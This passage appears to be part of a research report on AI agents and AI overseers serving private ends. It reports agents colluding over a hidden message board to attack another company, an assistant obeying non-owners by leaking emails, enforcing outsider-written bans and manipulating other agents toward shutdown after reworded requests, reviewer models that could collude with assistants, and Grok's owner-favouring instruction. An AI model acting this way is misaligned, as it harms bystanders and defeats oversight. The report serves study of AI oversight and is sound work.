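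In a far more serious failure, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests set up a hidden message board and coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. As of late August 2026, there was no public evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. The agents were trying to get the answers to their tests, so this was collusion among workers and did not involve a corrupt overseer. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests.

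### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of AI assistants. Each assistant had an owner, an email account, access to a chat server and control of its own virtual machine.

The assistants carried out many requests from people who were not their owners. One researcher claimed to be short of time and got the agent Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another shamed Ash for publishing his name without consent and rejected each apology until Ash deleted its notes about people and promised to leave the server. Ash reversed that promise after one message from its owner.

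The case closest to corrupt oversight also involved Ash, which had the power to remove people from the chat server. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document, and later added a list of banned members with alleged reasons. Ash enforced the bans by removing several people, including members of the research team. In another edit, the researcher told Ash to try to get other agents to shut down, and Ash sent one of them manipulative emails. Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them until it complied.

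The bans served the private purpose of the outsider who wrote them, and Ash had nothing to gain from them. The people removed were still no better off than they would have been under a moderator with a grudge. An overseer's independence therefore depends both on its own incentives and on who can edit the rules it reads.

Agents had a mixed influence on one another. Ash shared the constitution with another agent without being asked. In a more helpful exchange, the agent Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file and warned another agent, Mira, which had already complied with the same request. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but the team found no lasting record of this in Mira's memory files.

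Doug and Mira also rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the supposedly stolen account whether the owner still controlled it. Each then took the other's agreement as confirmation. Two overseers that rely on the same evidence provide little more protection than one.

An agent outside the study acted as a police officer, though no one had appointed it. It put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing a researcher's password, although the researcher had given Ash the password and asked Ash to delete the email containing it. The false accusation did not visibly benefit the accuser.

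Much of the trouble came from the set-up. The team gave the agents unrestricted control of their machines and let strangers message them, which went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on.

### Who can approve an action in commercial products

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined how three coding products, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode, divide the power to act. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and worked out which parties had to take part in each. A party could be the user, the AI assistant or a second model that reviews the assistant's requests. The table covers the products' main settings.

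| Product and setting | Reviewer | Outcomes possible, of 599 | Average number of parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask | User | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Auto | Model | 597 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | None | 599 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | None required | 537 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | User | 552 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | User and model | 552 | 2.84 |
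| Gemini CLI, Yolo | User, for 7 outcomes | 552 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | Model, and user for 7 outcomes | 552 | 1.99 |

Adding a reviewing model to Gemini CLI did not change what the product could do, but it made one more party necessary for all except 11 of the 552 outcomes. By contrast, giving Codex full access let the assistant bring about every outcome alone, compared with 53% in the other two settings.

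If the reviewing model has interests of its own, it matters whether it replaces the user's review or adds to it, which the averages don't show. In Codex's Auto setting, the reviewing model replaces the user. If it colluded with the assistant, the two could do everything the product allows, without asking the user. In Gemini CLI's Default setting, the reviewing model is an additional check, and the user would still have to confirm 473 of the outcomes even if the reviewer colluded with the assistant.

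A reviewer can also abuse its power to refuse. If Codex's reviewing model rejected everything, it would block the 279 outcomes that need its approval. It can also bring about another 134 outcomes by itself, which is more power than reviewing requires.

These figures describe what each product permits and contain no evidence that a reviewer has misused its position. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full party, even if it is careless or closely resembles the assistant. They note that people approve most permission requests, so a user's confirmation may also be a weak check. Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. A Codex assistant can create a helper agent with the same powers as its own, and neither needs the other's consent.

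### Operators that judge disputes on their own platforms

Anthropic observes that AI agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Some companies now offer agents a way to resolve disputes. On Abba Baba, a platform where agents trade with each other, software holds the buyer's payment until the deal is complete, and the platform's own AI service rules on disputes. The company stresses that a program carries out each ruling automatically, but this doesn't make the judge independent, because Abba Baba holds the role that submits rulings to the program.

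Other operators are less involved in deciding disputes. The marketplace Agoragentic treats its AI's review of a dispute as advice and leaves it off by default. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer claims to randomly chosen outside jurors, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. In July 2026, 27 companies launched the Internet Court, a common standard for settling disputes between agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

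No public record shows any of these operators judging a case in which its own agent was a party. The risk is still real. Horton (2024) argues in *Forced Robot Arbitration* that AI judges are most likely to spread in arbitration that companies impose. A company that chose the AI judge for complaints against itself would be in the same position as the Gujarat factories that chose their own auditors.

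Online shops already decide whether rival agents may use their sites. Goswami (2026) reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September 2026, while Shopify admitted it. Amazon says outside agents should operate openly and respect a site's decision about whether to take part. Neely (2026), in *Agentic commerce defaults*, objects that Amazon's own agent, Buy for Me, shops on other retailers' sites unless they opt out. eBay has also restricted Muse while building AI into its own marketplace, according to Apetrei (2026) in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*.

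These companies have a commercial interest in keeping rivals' agents out, but they may also worry about security or about who pays for a mistaken order. The public evidence can't show how much each reason mattered. The companies themselves set these rules, so the cases don't show how an AI overseer with the same interest would behave.

The clearest documented case of an AI checker with instructions that favoured its owner is Grok, the assistant built into the social network X. Users often ask it to check claims, as Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes. Elon Musk owns both X and xAI, the company that makes Grok, as VentureBeat notes. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions were to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

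Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed this and said an employee had added the line without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). The company removed it after users complained. The instruction had not fully worked, since Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title of biggest spreader of disinformation on X (Euronews, 2025).

The line served the owner's interest whether or not the owner wanted it. If Babuschkin's account is right, it was a poor instruction from one employee, and Grok followed it. Users could find it because xAI let them see Grok's instructions. Grok was checking people's claims, not other agents' work, but an operator could use a similar line to bias an AI that judges other agents.

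### Why these cases cannot give rates

Public cases can't show how often AI overseers serve private ends, because they don't include how many decisions overseers made or how many of those decisions a private end changed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* records the losses at the Wall Street Journal's vending machine, but no matching list exists of AI managers that caused no trouble.

The people who produced these cases were often looking for failures. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to prove that weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and did not record every failed attack. Anthropic's employees kept trying to trick Claudius but gradually lost interest, so the same shop's figures would have differed from month to month. Cash approved eight requests for every one it refused, but this ratio isn't an error rate because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests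 deserved refusal.

The published record may also favour striking cases. A manager that gives away a PlayStation makes a better story than a reviewer that slightly favours its operator's products, which may never attract attention. The lack of confirmed cases of an AI overseer pursuing its own ends at work is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.
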